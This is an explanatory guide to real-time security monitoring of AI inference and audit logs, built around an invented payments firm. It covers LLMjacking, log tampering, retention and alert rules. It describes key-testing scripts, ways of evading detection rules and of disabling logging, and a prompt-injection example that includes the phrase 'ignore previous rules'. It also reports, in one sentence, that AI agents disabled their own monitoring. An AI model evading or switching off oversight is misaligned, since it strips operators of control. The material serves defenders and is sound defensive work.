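# Monitoring AI inference logs in real time for abnormal requests and unauthorised model changes: alerts and escalation

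## What does an AI system record, and which records matter to a security team?

Organisations that run or rent AI models keep two kinds of record. An *inference log* records requests for inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. It includes who sent each request, when, which model was used, and how much text went in and came out. Some logs also include the text itself. An *audit log* records administrative actions, such as uploading a dataset, starting a training job or changing a setting.

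Security teams search these records for signs of theft, sabotage and error. Most use a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs, applies detection rules and raises alerts. A typical rule compares a measurement with a *baseline*, the range that is normal for that user, key or model at that time, and raises an alert when the measurement crosses a *threshold*. Someone then investigates and, if necessary, *escalates* the alert, which means passing it to people with more authority or expertise, following set rules and time limits.

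The example from here on is Brackwater, an invented company that handles card payments for small shops and has two AI systems. The first is a customer chatbot that runs on a rented language model. Brackwater is the *operator* (it deploys the system), and another company is the *provider* (it supplies the model or the cloud service). Brackwater steers the chatbot with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The second system detects fraud. Brackwater's engineers took an openly available model and *fine-tune* it every month, meaning they train it further on new data, in this case recent card transactions. Both systems run on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The chatbot uses Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, and the fraud model uses SageMaker AI, the AWS service for training and hosting models.

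### One chatbot request

At 10:42 a shopkeeper types "Why has my payout not arrived?" into the chat window. Brackwater's server adds the system prompt and the conversation so far, then sends the whole text through a gateway, a program that sits between the company's own software and the model. The gateway forwards it to Bedrock, and the answer streams back a few words at a time. The exchange leaves these traces:

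| Field | Value | Where Brackwater finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1 Dec 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | every record |
| Request ID | 7f3c-e91a | both AWS records |
| Identity | role "chat-server-prod" | both AWS records |
| Access key | temporary key ending 4QX7 | AWS audit log |
| Source address | 192.0.2.14 | AWS audit log |
| Model version | rented model, version 3.1 | both AWS records |
| Input tokens | 1,912 | AWS inference log |
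| Output tokens | 88 | AWS inference log |
| Latency | 2.3 seconds | gateway |
| Status | success | gateway |
| Tag | session 55102 | AWS inference log, if Brackwater supplies it |

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of one. Providers usually bill by the token. The shopkeeper's six words account for perhaps ten of the 1,912 input tokens. The system prompt and the earlier conversation make up the rest.

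No single AWS record holds the full line. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* gives the format of the inference log, which includes the identity, model and token counts but not the access key or source address. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records both of these and each ordinary call to a rented model, as the sample entries in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* show. AWS's *Model Invocations* describes latency as a dashboard metric, so Brackwater times individual requests at its gateway.

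The identity and address in the log line belong to Brackwater's server. The line doesn't mention the shopkeeper, because the provider deals only with Brackwater. To trace a request back to a customer, Brackwater has to attach its own tag. *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (AWS, 2026) reports that AWS extended such tags to two more types of call in May. The tag is the only field that the caller fills in, so a thief with a working key can leave it blank or copy a plausible one. This makes the tag more useful for accounting than for proving who sent a request.

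The default logging settings are worth checking before anyone writes a detection rule. AWS leaves Bedrock's inference log off until the customer enables it, and the log then covers only calls through the "bedrock-runtime" address. If a developer moves the chatbot to the newer "bedrock-mantle" address, the chatbot keeps working but that log no longer records its requests.

When a model streams its answer, the final token count is available only once the answer has finished, so CloudTrail writes an extra event at that point, with the same name, identity and address as the original call. Each streamed answer produces two events, or four if the customer also pays for the more detailed class of records. A rule that counts every event will therefore report two or four times the true number of streamed requests.

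### One fine-tuning job

The fraud model leaves a different trail. On the last day of November an engineer starts the monthly update:

| Time (UTC) | Action | Record | On by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon 18:05 | Uploads a file of November's transactions | storage "data event" in CloudTrail | no |
| Mon 18:20 | Starts a training job, learning rate 0.0002 | "management event" in CloudTrail; settings in Brackwater's own tracking system | AWS part only |
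| Mon 21:47 | Creates model version 15 | management event "CreateModel"; model registry | AWS part only |
| Tue 09:30 | Puts version 15 into service | management event "CreateEndpoint"; model registry | AWS part only |

The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that people choose for training, unlike a weight, which the model learns. The *model registry* stores approved model versions and shows which one is in use.

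The right-hand column matters most. By default, AWS logs management events, which are actions that create or change resources, but it logs data events, such as writing a file to storage, only if the customer turns them on and pays for them. The default trail therefore starts at 18:20, after the training file has arrived, so it misses the upload of the file an attacker would use to corrupt the fraud model.

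The same default leaves the fraud model's daily calls out of the log. A call to a rented model on Bedrock usually counts as a management event, but a call to a model that the customer hosts on SageMaker AI counts as a data event. Even when such a call is logged, the record omits the request's contents. Brackwater therefore has to keep its own log of the transactions the model scored and the result for each.

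Settings also need to be recorded outside the audit log. For one type of training session, AWS logs that an operation ran and who ran it, but blanks out the configuration for security reasons. To find out whether somebody raised the learning rate tenfold, an analyst must look in the system where the engineers track their experiments.

### Joining the two

Requests are logged separately from administrative actions because they come in by the million and may contain customers' words, while administrative actions are few and mostly harmless to store. Different teams also tend to own the two kinds of record. OpenAI separates them for its API customers too. Its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an audit log of keys, users, projects and settings that is separate from the content of requests and answers. The account's owner must enable this log.

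*Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary last updated in 2025, finds similar gaps on other clouds. Google's administrative log is always on, but its more detailed records are optional. According to the guide, visibility on Microsoft's Azure is poor unless the customer puts a gateway in front of the model.

Suppose that at 03:10 one of Brackwater's keys starts sending forty times its usual number of requests. The inference log shows the volume and the identity behind it. The spike alone could be a runaway test. The audit log shows that an administrator's account created the key at 02:51, from an address nobody at Brackwater has used before. New keys are also routine, and OpenAI's *Audit Logs* has a standard event type for them, "api_key.created". But the two events together, nineteen minutes apart, are reason enough to wake someone.

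A security team can also start from a change in the model's output and join the logs to look for the cause. If the fraud model starts flagging half as many payments on Tuesday morning, only the audit log and the registry show that version 15 went live at 09:30. The SIEM links records by shared fields: request ID, access key, identity, model version and time. It has to sort the entries itself, since CloudTrail files list events in no particular order.

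### Three signals and their innocent doubles

Brackwater's security team looks for three things.

| Signal | Where it appears | Harmless events that look the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surge in requests | inference log, gateway, later the bill | a sales campaign; a payout delay that sends every shopkeeper to the chatbot; a load test; software stuck in a retry loop; double-counted streaming events |
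| Dataset upload that nobody approved | storage data events; the provider's record of uploaded files | the monthly update, run a day early; a corrected file under a new name; an approval that someone forgot to write down |
| Suspicious edit to hyperparameters, a prompt or a model file | audit log, version history of prompts, experiment tracking, model registry | an urgent prompt fix; a rollback to an older model; an automatic search for better hyperparameters |

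A surge may mean *LLMjacking*, the use of stolen keys or cloud credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. A surge on the fraud model may mean someone is testing which kinds of payment get through.

In the automatic search in the last row, an engineer starts one tuning job, and SageMaker AI then launches a series of training jobs, each with different hyperparameters. This is normal work, but a rule that watches for unusual settings may flag it as sabotage. AWS labels the events it generates itself "AwsServiceEvent" and those that come from a customer's request "AwsApiCall". Filtering on that field helps with tuning jobs and also removes the extra streaming events. Most of the other normal events that resemble attacks have no such label, and a security team can tell them apart only by knowing the business, such as whether a campaign is running or whether someone approved a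 file.

### What official guidance requires

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements on organisations that choose to follow it and "should" for recommendations. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, based a technical specification on the code in April 2025 and then a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard dates from 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption does not make it law, although ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as supporting the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the UK planned to bring its code into line with the standard. The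 four provisions on monitoring were already word for word the same in the code and the standard.

Both texts divide duties between Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators, who deploy one. An organisation can be both, as Brackwater is for the fraud model, which it adapts and runs. For the chatbot, it is certainly a System Operator, and it would do well to take on the Developer's duties for the parts it builds, such as the system prompt.

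Under the requirements, System Operators *shall* log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. Developers *shall* keep an audit trail that includes the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts. Both *shall* have a tested incident plan.

As a recommendation, System Operators *should* analyse their logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour. System Operators and Developers *should* track performance over time to catch sudden or gradual changes that could affect security, and *should* monitor a model's internal states where that would help against threats. Developers *should* keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration.

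A company could thus meet the logging requirement by keeping records that nobody reads. The code also requires an audit trail of the life cycle of prompts but makes a log of changes to them optional, though it is hard to see how a company could produce the audit trail without the log. Neither document sets an alert threshold or a maximum delay for this monitoring.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, gives more practical detail. It follows four scenarios: an organisation that builds a chatbot on a rented model, a mid-size software company that further trains an open-access model to detect fraud, a technology company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access language model for a specific use. Brackwater fits the first two almost exactly.

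For the chatbot, Sotiropoulos suggests logging timestamps, session IDs and response times, and generally leaving out the full text of prompts, though security teams dispute that omission. The system should alert administrators when someone modifies a critical prompt template that contains safety rules. For the fraud model, the guide recommends logging access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions, with an alert when weights or parameters change outside the normal deployment process. The company selling model access watches for spikes in requests to particular services. The small organisation asks its users to send an email if something looks wrong, which costs little but is slow. The guide defines "regularly" as anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones.

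### How fast is "real time"?

In practice, "real time" covers delays from seconds to most of a working day, depending on where the check runs. A gateway can count requests as they pass and refuse the next one within seconds. A scheduled SIEM rule takes minutes, because the record has to arrive and then the rule has to run. AWS lets customers send inference records to a log service that forwards them as a stream, or to storage in compressed batches. Billing data usually lags by hours.

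If an intruder sends 1,000 requests a minute, a gateway that reacts in five seconds lets about 80 through. A rule that runs every five minutes, on records that arrive five minutes late, can let 10,000 through. By the time a billing alert arrives after eight hours, the intruder has sent 480,000.

The gateway is fast, but it records only the traffic that passes through it. If someone copies a Brackwater key and calls Bedrock from another machine, the gateway will have no record of the call. Brackwater will probably need at least a few minutes to detect that kind of theft. Its most useful check is then to compare CloudTrail with the gateway's log, because a chatbot request that appears only in CloudTrail came from somewhere else.

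Uploaded training files can take longer to affect customers than edits to the system prompt. November's training file arrived at 18:05 on Monday and affected no customer until 09:30 on Tuesday, so an alert about a bad file could come hours after the upload and still be in time. A change to the chatbot's system prompt can apply to the next shopkeeper who writes in, so there may be no time to catch it first.

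## How much should be logged, and how are the logs protected?

A shopkeeper who asks Brackwater's chatbot about a late payout may type a bank account number, a customer's name or a complaint about a member of staff. If Brackwater logs the full text of requests, it stores all of this a second time, in a system that analysts search every day.

Sotiropoulos advises operators to log only *metadata* (facts about a request, such as its time and session), except for text that they have anonymised or explicitly need for troubleshooting. This fits data protection law, which expects companies to hold no more personal data than they need. A stolen metadata log also reveals far less than stolen conversations would.

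In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the attacks and give nearly the opposite advice. To catch *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, they want logs to include the raw prompt and the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. A program can search the prompt for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" or for fake markers that make the model treat the rest of a message as new orders. In one of their examples, hidden text on a product-review page tells an AI agent that the user has authorised a tip and instructs it to call the payment tool immediately. The request that leads the agent to that page comes from a normal user and has a normal length, so its metadata looks normal.

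The UK guide allows text to be logged for troubleshooting, so the two positions differ mainly over whether to keep the text of requests that looked harmless at the time. Brackwater has to decide what to store when a request arrives, but it may learn only weeks later, after an alert, which conversations it needed.

How much the text matters depends on the attack. Any edit to a text changes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from it. The same text always gives the same hash.

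| Event | What metadata and hashes show | What only the content shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief sends thousands of requests with a stolen key | the surge, the key, the address, the token counts | what the thief used the model for |
| Somebody uploads an unapproved training file | who uploaded it, when, and its name and hash | whether the data would corrupt the model |
| Somebody edits the system prompt | that the prompt's hash changed | the new instructions |
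| Somebody alters a help page that the chatbot looks up | that the page's hash changed | whether the page now contains orders for the model |
| A user types "ignore previous rules" | usually nothing | the attempt |
| The chatbot reveals another shop's details | usually nothing | the leak |
| A fraudster tests the fraud model with slightly different payments | perhaps a rise in requests | the pattern in the amounts |

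Metadata is enough to detect surges and most unauthorised changes, but not always to assess them. It is a weak means of detecting attacks made through the text of a request.

### Between all and nothing

Several of the signals that Zhang and colleagues propose can be calculated from the text without keeping it. One is the number of tokens per character. English text averages roughly one token for every four characters, but if an attacker puts invisible characters between the letters of "Steal" to get past a filter, the word becomes five tokens. Another is the distance between a message and the usual questions, which a program measures by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Brackwater's gateway can calculate both signals as the request passes, store the two results and discard the text. This works only for attacks whose signals somebody decided to measure beforehand.

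Hashing suits texts that should stay the same, such as system prompts and help pages. It does little for chat messages, because an attacker who changes one character gets a new hash. It also hides short items poorly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a laptop can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

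Redaction software removes personal details from logs before they are stored. It works well on card numbers, which have a fixed format, but less well on names or personal stories. Redaction can also destroy evidence, but if the software replaces each card number with a label, an analyst can still see that a single answer contained forty card numbers.

Sampling keeps the full text of only some requests. Google Cloud lets customers choose the fraction, and a rate of 0.1 logs 10% of requests. If each request has the same independent chance *p* of being sampled, the chance of recording at least one of *n* malicious requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10%, a surge of 1,000 requests leaves about 100 records, which is plenty. But a single injected message has a 90% chance of not being recorded, and an attacker would have to send 22 for Brackwater to have a 90% chance of recording at least one.

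A company can also keep the text but limit who reads it and for how long. Google has built some of these choices into its products. Its tool for building agents records only metadata by default once an agent is deployed, and Google Cloud's *Manage observability settings* shows separate switches for general logging and sensitive content. Bedrock's inference log is less convenient because each entry holds the metadata and the text together. AWS also applies the logging configuration to a whole account in a Region (a geographical area with its own group of AWS data centres), so a company cannot give two applications in the same account and Region different settings.

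Brackwater splits the records itself. A small program copies the metadata of every chatbot request into a log kept for a year. The redacted text stays in encrypted storage for 30 days. An investigator needs a second person's approval to open it, and the system records each opening. When an alert fires, the investigator copies the relevant conversations into the case file before they expire. The 30-day limit is based on a guess about how long an attack might go unnoticed, and it will be too short for a slow attack.

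### How long to keep the records

Sotiropoulos's examples set retention periods of one year for a chatbot's metadata and six months for the training logs of a small open-access project. For the fraud model, the guide gives "X years per financial regulations" without specifying the number.

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for *high-risk* systems, which it defines through lists of products and uses. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Companies that supply them must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must companies that use them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions subject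 to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in service before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

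Brackwater's fraud model may be exempt altogether. The copy of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the exclusion applies where fraud detection is the main intended purpose. Brackwater would need to reassess this if it began using the fraud score to decide which shop owners could get a loan.

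Logs may need to be kept longer for security than the law requires. A bad training file can affect decisions for as long as any model trained on it stays in service, so Brackwater keeps the record of each upload at least that long. CloudTrail's default history would be too short. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a guide to the theft of model access, notes that the console shows the last 90 days of management events for one Region. To keep events longer, the customer has to set up a separate "trail", which can also cover several Regions.

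The provider may also keep a copy of requests, but some customers sign *zero data retention* contracts, under which it keeps none. The customer's own log is then the only possible record of the text, so if it holds only metadata, nobody can reconstruct what an attacker typed. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that Google keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 90 days by default on standard terms, that customers can ask to opt out, and that eight separate areas determine whether a customer really has zero retention.

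Some models are not available on those terms. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Anthropic requires a tamper-proof log of prompts and answers for certain advanced models, and its safety staff receive the log in real time to look for abuse. A company that has promised its customers that no outsider will keep their messages has to check for such a requirement before it changes models.

### Requests that leave no record

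A missing record often has a dull cause, such as a setting that nobody changed. AWS and Google both leave important logs off, and the logs have limits even when they are on:

| Record | Default | Limits once it is on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Bedrock, inference log | off | covers one account in one Region; omits calls through "bedrock-mantle" |
| Google Cloud, request-response log for rented models | off | may be a sample; omits Claude models called through global or multi-region addresses; drops request-answer pairs over 10 MB |
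| Google Cloud, access log for models that the customer deploys | off | gives details such as time and latency |
| Google Cloud, "data access" audit log of model use | off | viewing it in the console requires a special role |

The Google defaults come from Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*, *Use online inference logging* and *Enable Data Access audit logs*.

Enabling the inference log covers only one Region, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Brackwater runs its chatbot in London and enables the log there. A thief with sufficiently broad credentials can call the same model in Oregon, where Brackwater has no application and has never enabled the log. CloudTrail still records the call, but not its text. AWS adds that thieves who use models in an account with no AI application do not usually turn on the inference log. Brackwater should enable the log in every Region where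 its account can call models, and block model calls in all other Regions.

A detection rule that searches only Bedrock's log entries will also miss an instruction in a very long document. Bedrock puts up to 100 KB of text in a log entry, roughly 25,000 tokens of English. It stores anything longer as a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage and leaves a reference in the entry.

Even with the inference log off, AWS provides counts of calls and tokens for each model as ordinary usage metrics. These are enough to show a surge, but not the content of requests.

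When applications share a key, their requests are logged, but the log doesn't show which application sent them. Suppose a chatbot sends 20,000 requests a day, and a small internal tool that summarises emails sends 200 with the same key. A thief copies the key from the email tool and sends 2,000 requests. Total traffic on the key rises by about 10%, which could be normal variation. If the tool had its own key, its traffic would be eleven times the normal level. Giving each application its own identity solves most of this problem, because Bedrock records the caller's identity automatically, and it works better than relying on optional tags.

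### Keeping intruders away from the logs

An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can delete everything it controls, including the logs of the intrusion. The usual defence is to copy the logs to *append-only* storage in a separate cloud account with different administrators. Systems can add records to this storage, but nobody can change or delete them before a set date.

On Bedrock this takes an extra step, because AWS delivers the inference log only to storage in the same account and Region. Brackwater runs a job that copies new files to the separate account every few minutes. An intruder can still destroy records, but only those the job has not yet copied.

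Append-only storage conflicts with deleting text after 30 days, and with a customer's request to erase personal data. This is another reason to separate metadata from conversations. Brackwater locks the metadata for a year and keeps the conversations out of the locked copy. Sotiropoulos also recommends encrypting logs in storage and in transit, and restricting who can read them.

A chain of hashes can reveal tampering that the lock failed to prevent. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so if someone alters or removes an entry in the middle, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone could still cut off the end of the chain or rebuild it all, so Brackwater regularly stores the latest hash somewhere else.

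False entries can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry, the measurements a system sends out about itself, as a way of poisoning a live system's data. If an intruder slowly adds invented requests to a log, the baseline rises and a later theft looks normal. AWS's sample policy for the log storage grants write access to the Bedrock service when it acts for the customer's own account, and Brackwater lets nobody else write to that storage.

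Turning logging off is also simpler than editing records. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), a detection rule from the SIEM vendor Elastic, searches CloudTrail for actions that delete or overwrite the inference log's configuration. Elastic rates the alert as high severity because either action can disable every other rule that relies on the inference log.

Overwriting is the harder of the two to judge, because an administrator moving the logs to new storage performs the same action as an intruder redirecting them. The analyst has to check the new destination and whether anyone approved the change. If nobody did, Elastic advises restoring the approved destination, confirming that records are arriving again, and treating anything sent elsewhere as exposed. Elastic warns that the attacker may control the new storage, but because AWS restricts destinations, the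 redirected logs seem more likely to be in forgotten storage in Brackwater's own account.

Elastic also recommends limiting both actions to a few administrative roles. This protects against a company's own AI agents as well as intruders. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

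### Noticing that logs have stopped

Logs can be lost without any change to the logging configuration. Someone can remove Bedrock's permission to write to the storage, or add a rule that deletes every file after a day. AWS suggests organisation-wide policies to restrict such deletion rules. A faulty software update can also stop the logs, so Brackwater needs an alert that fires when expected logs don't arrive, whatever the reason.

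When no requests appear in the log, it can be hard to tell whether logging has failed or nobody is using the chatbot. If requests arrive independently at an average of λ a minute, the chance of seeing none for *t* minutes is e^(−λt). At midday the chatbot receives about 20 requests a minute, so one silent minute has a chance of about two in a billion and justifies an immediate alert. At four in the morning it receives one every ten minutes, and half an hour of silence has a chance of about 5%. An alert triggered by half an hour of silence at that time would wake someone unnecessarily several times a month. Real requests also arrive in clusters, which makes long silences more common than the formula predicts.

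Brackwater gets round this by creating its own traffic. Every five minutes, a program sends the chatbot's model a short test request with a known tag in each Region the company uses, and a second program checks that the record arrives. If two records in a row are missing, the alert fires. The requests cost almost nothing, and they test the whole route from the model to the SIEM.

Brackwater compares the two AWS logs to detect whether somebody has removed a few selected records, which test requests cannot reveal. Every request ID that CloudTrail records for a Bedrock model call should also appear in the inference log. An unmatched ID may mean that somebody deleted the entry or that nobody enabled logging in that Region. CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only, so analysts who compare the logs by hand will miss all of these calls if they filter for changes only.

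Both checks run in the separate log account because an intruder who controlled the main account could otherwise turn off the alarm along with the logs.

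## What does stolen or abusive use of a model look like in the logs?

LLMjacking is probably the most expensive abuse that Brackwater's logs will show. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2026. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies, and the thieves most often got in with a valid key or login. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others, called "LLM Mixers" in the study, turn the access into money.

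A mixer collects keys from many victims and puts them behind its own gateway. Its subscribers send their requests to the gateway, which forwards each one with a stolen key, and the provider bills the key's owner. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while shifting almost $1 million in costs to a single victim. It also describes a case with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours.

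*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the study, puts both figures in one episode and names the service as Jet Night. If the figures do belong together, each request cost just under $2. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the shopkeeper's question about a late payout cost Brackwater about one cent. Either Jet Night's subscribers were sending very large requests, as AI agents do when they work through large files, or the bill built up over more than eight hours. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes Google as calling the largest charges "cumulative", which fits the longer period better.

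Half a million calls in eight hours is just over 1,000 a minute, about fifty times the midday traffic of Brackwater's chatbot. Almost any rule that counts requests would trigger an alert, but charges build up until someone revokes the key. Google saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and at that rate each hour of delay could cost over $4,000.

Sugue reports that in several incidents the company had never used the service until the intruder switched it on, so there was no normal traffic to compare with. The activation is the best signal in these cases, and Sugue recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. Brackwater can also alert on a single call to any model or Region it doesn't use, since it expects no calls there.

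### How the trade has changed since 2024

The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers the company monitored, who usually sent Bedrock a few hundred requests a day. On 11 July 2024 they sent 61,000 in three hours, about a third of the rate in Google's case. Sysdig calculated that a thief using the most advanced models of the time could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, and two years later Google found bills of that size.

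About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined were for role-play. One user was apparently a student in Russia, where providers had restricted access, who was working on a university project about chatbots. The sample over-represents careless thieves, because Sysdig could read prompts only where inference logging was on. More careful thieves checked the logging setting first and did not use a stolen key if logging was on. By September 2024, some were deleting the logging configuration instead.

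Thieves also became more willing to enable models themselves. Sysdig saw them use the calls "PutFoundationModelEntitlement" and "PutUseCaseForModelAccess", which CloudTrail logs even when they fail. Sysdig warns companies not to rely on disabling a model for security, since anyone with sufficient permissions can enable it.

### The steps before the surge

A thief with a list of stolen keys has to find out which ones work. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, published by the monitoring company Datadog, takes apart two scripts that do this for Bedrock. The longer one makes its calls in this order, and the mass use comes afterwards:

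| Step | AWS call | What the thief learns or gains | Harmless use of the same call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check | "GetCallerIdentity" | the account and user behind the key | command-line tools and deployment scripts |
| Model listing, Region by Region | "ListFoundationModels", then "ListInferenceProfiles" | which models each Region offers | a developer choosing a model |
| Tiny test request | "Converse" | whether the key can run a model | a monitoring test |
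| Credit lookup (optional) | "GetCredits" | how much promotional credit the account has | a finance team checking the account |
| Mass use | "Converse" or "InvokeModel", often in several Regions | free use of the models, or something to sell | a sales campaign or load test |

The test request contains the single word "ping" and limits the answer to four tokens. The script tries small, cheap models by default and treats any successful answer as proof that the key is usable. If an account has never submitted the form Anthropic requires from new customers, the script detects the resulting error and stops trying Anthropic's models in that Region. This evidence comes from the attackers' code, so it shows which calls to expect but not how often thieves make all of them.

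CloudTrail records the test, but only the inference log shows how many tokens it used. The test sends very few tokens and gets at most four back, which is unusual for a chatbot that explains late payouts. Antipov reports that some thieves set the output limit at one token, so Brackwater's rule matches any very short answer rather than only those of exactly four tokens.

The test requests that Brackwater sends to check its own logs look much the same. The rule has to ignore them. It should recognise them by the sending program's identity and source address, because a thief could copy the tag.

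Some thieves test credentials without running any real queries. Sysdig describes a script that did this for ten AI services to learn what each credential allowed and what its quotas were. It also looked up the logging settings where it could. A rule that triggers only on a successful model response would have missed it. Repeated errors and lookups of the logging configuration are therefore worth recording, even though a single error or lookup is usually harmless.

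Attackers can start testing stolen keys almost immediately. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, planted fake AWS keys on machines set up to attract attackers. On 29 August, a visitor from a server in Tokyo took seventeen sets of keys from one of these machines. Within ten seconds, someone was trying them on Bedrock with the cheapest text-generating model that Amazon sells.

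Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy key, so hrbrmstr needed no baseline and could raise an alert on the first call. Brackwater could plant a few decoy keys in its own code repositories and file stores, though they would reveal only thieves who happened to pick them up.

### Catching the sequence

Most of the early steps are too common to investigate one by one. A *sequence rule* looks for several events in a set order within a set time. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a short example. The rule groups CloudTrail entries by access key and raises an alert if the same key does two things within 15 minutes:

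1. It successfully lists the available models.
2. It then successfully runs one.

The rule applies only to keys that start with "AKIA", the prefix AWS gives to long-term keys. Most production systems use a role with temporary keys, as Brackwater's chatbot does, so using a long-term key to explore the models and then run one is unusual. Elastic rates the alert high severity.

Suppose Brackwater's developers list models ten times a month with long-term keys, and each key also runs a model once a day at a random time. The chance that a model call falls in the 15 minutes after a listing is 15/1,440, or about 1%, so ten listings a month would produce about one false alert every ten months. In practice there would be more, because developers often look up a model to try it. Elastic's example of a false positive is a developer using Bedrock for the first time with a long-term key. An analyst can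 usually find out whether an alert is false by asking the developer.

The rule is most useful if some time passes between the test and the surge. Suppose a thief finds an old Brackwater key in public code and tests it successfully at 02:14. Even with a ten-minute delay, the alert comes by about 02:25. If the thief sells the key and the buyer starts at 03:30, Brackwater has an hour to act. If the surge starts straight after the test, the alert comes too late to prevent it. A gap is plausible because the scripts McCloskey examined save working keys to a file, and the people who steal keys are often not the people who resell access. The gap could be anything from seconds to weeks.

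An intruder can get round the rule in several ways:

- **Steal a temporary key.** The rule ignores these. Brackwater's chatbot never needs to list models, so a separate rule can raise an alert whenever the chatbot's role does so.
- **Skip the listing.** Model names are public, and a thief can simply try a popular one.
- **Wait.** Sixteen minutes between the two calls is enough.
- **Change keys.** The Hacker News describes intruders who used a stolen login to create new access keys. If one key lists the models and another runs them, neither completes the sequence.

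Grouping events by account instead of by key would solve the last problem, but one developer's listing and another's ordinary model call could then together trigger the alert. Brackwater runs both versions and gives the broader one a lower priority. AWS also sells a detection service, GuardDuty, that looks for unusual use of models without requiring a fixed sequence.

### Two intrusions run by AI

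*AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent spent two weeks looking for Bedrock credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company, but never got as far as testing a key. The attacker opened a handful of disposable accounts in late October and at first sent few requests. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and two smaller bursts followed the next day.

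Many of these requests were attempts to trick Perplexity's servers into contacting the cloud's *metadata service*, an internal address from which a server collects its own temporary keys. Elastic's sequence rule would not have flagged keys stolen this way. All the attempts failed, so no stolen model use would appear in an inference log.

Perplexity's agent platform detected the probing in the application logs and alerted the security team early enough to trace the attacker's server while the attack was still under way. Perplexity sells the platform and has a reason to praise it, and the company says its access checks were what blocked the attempts. The server held files about other targets, and Perplexity notified two companies it identified from them. At one, the attacker's agent had found a customer's working credential in the deleted history of a code repository and used it to take control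 of that customer's workspace.

A slower part of the attack is more useful for writing detection rules. The agent guessed the names of files that might contain secrets, and CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 names over 14 hours. At between four and five a minute, these were too few to stand out in a busy company's storage traffic. But an ordinary program requests files that exist, and if one is missing, it tends to request the same file again. A rule that counts how many different missing files are requested would therefore detect the agent quickly. Brackwater could run such a rule only with storage data events turned on.

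Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs another AI-run intrusion from CloudTrail logs. The intruder used eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. At its fastest, the intruder made one call every 2.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person typing, though a deployment script could do it. Elastic built two detections for this activity.

The 16 days are harder to deal with than the 141 milliseconds. A rule that groups events by key treats eight identities as eight unrelated users, and a 15-minute window misses steps that are days apart. An analyst needs the logs of all four accounts in one place to connect these events. An alert on one identity should start a search for others that share its source address, its software or an unusual order of calls.

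### Customers who copy a model

A paying customer can also misuse a model, and then there is no stolen key or break-in to find. The customer may be doing it for *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation has legitimate uses, but providers generally forbid customers from using it to build a competing model.

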